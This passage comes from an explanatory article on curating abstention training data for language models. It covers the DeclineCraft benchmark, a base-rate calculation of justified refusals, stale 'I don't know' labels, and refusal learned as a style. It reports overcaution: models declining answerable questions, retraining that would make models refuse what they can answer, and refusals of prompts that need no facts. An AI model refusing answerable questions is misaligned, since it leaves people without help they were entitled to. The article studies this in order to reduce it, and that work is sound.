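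Prompts can cause over-refusal too. On *DeclineCraft*, Thakur and colleagues found that a prompt telling models to answer only from the supplied passages made them decline many answerable questions. The share of justified refusals also depends on the mixture of questions. Suppose a model declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 55% of answerable ones. With *DeclineCraft*'s 300 unanswerable and 700 answerable questions, about 40% of its refusals would be justified. If 5% of a system's real questions were unanswerable, only about 8% of its refusals would be justified. A curator should therefore test abstention data on a realistic mixture of questions.

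### When the labels go out of date

A training label of "I don't know" can become false before training is finished. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct only on questions it already answered well, then retested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had started below 50%. A rise did not always mean that the model now knew the answer, but the result suggests that some "I don't know" labels would have been wrong by then. Their method, CRaFT, uses this trial run to find questions on which the model is improving and does not relabel them as "I don't know".

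Changing the base model creates the same problem on a larger scale, because reusing the old labels would train a stronger model to refuse questions it can answer. The label "the passage doesn't say" avoids this problem as long as the passage stays in the prompt. However, a benchmark like *DeclineCraft* needs newer questions once models have trained on the later wiki pages.

### Refusals learned as a style

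A model may also learn how to phrase a refusal without learning when to use it. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the model. That may work for one product, but it doesn't help wherever someone omits the instruction.

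In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, post-training raised refusal rates almost to the maximum, but some responses both refused and tried to answer. A filter that searches for phrases such as "I can't determine" would accept these responses as abstentions. The opposite failure, refusing a prompt that needs no facts, appeared in Recall Rewrite.

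Paired examples could make it harder for a model to learn refusal as a style. For the Skerra question, the two prompts would be identical except that only one would include a sentence naming Orr. The gold answers would be "Thomas Orr designed it" and "The passage doesn't name the designer". Neither the topic nor the wording of the question would indicate which answer to give, so the model would have to read the passage.
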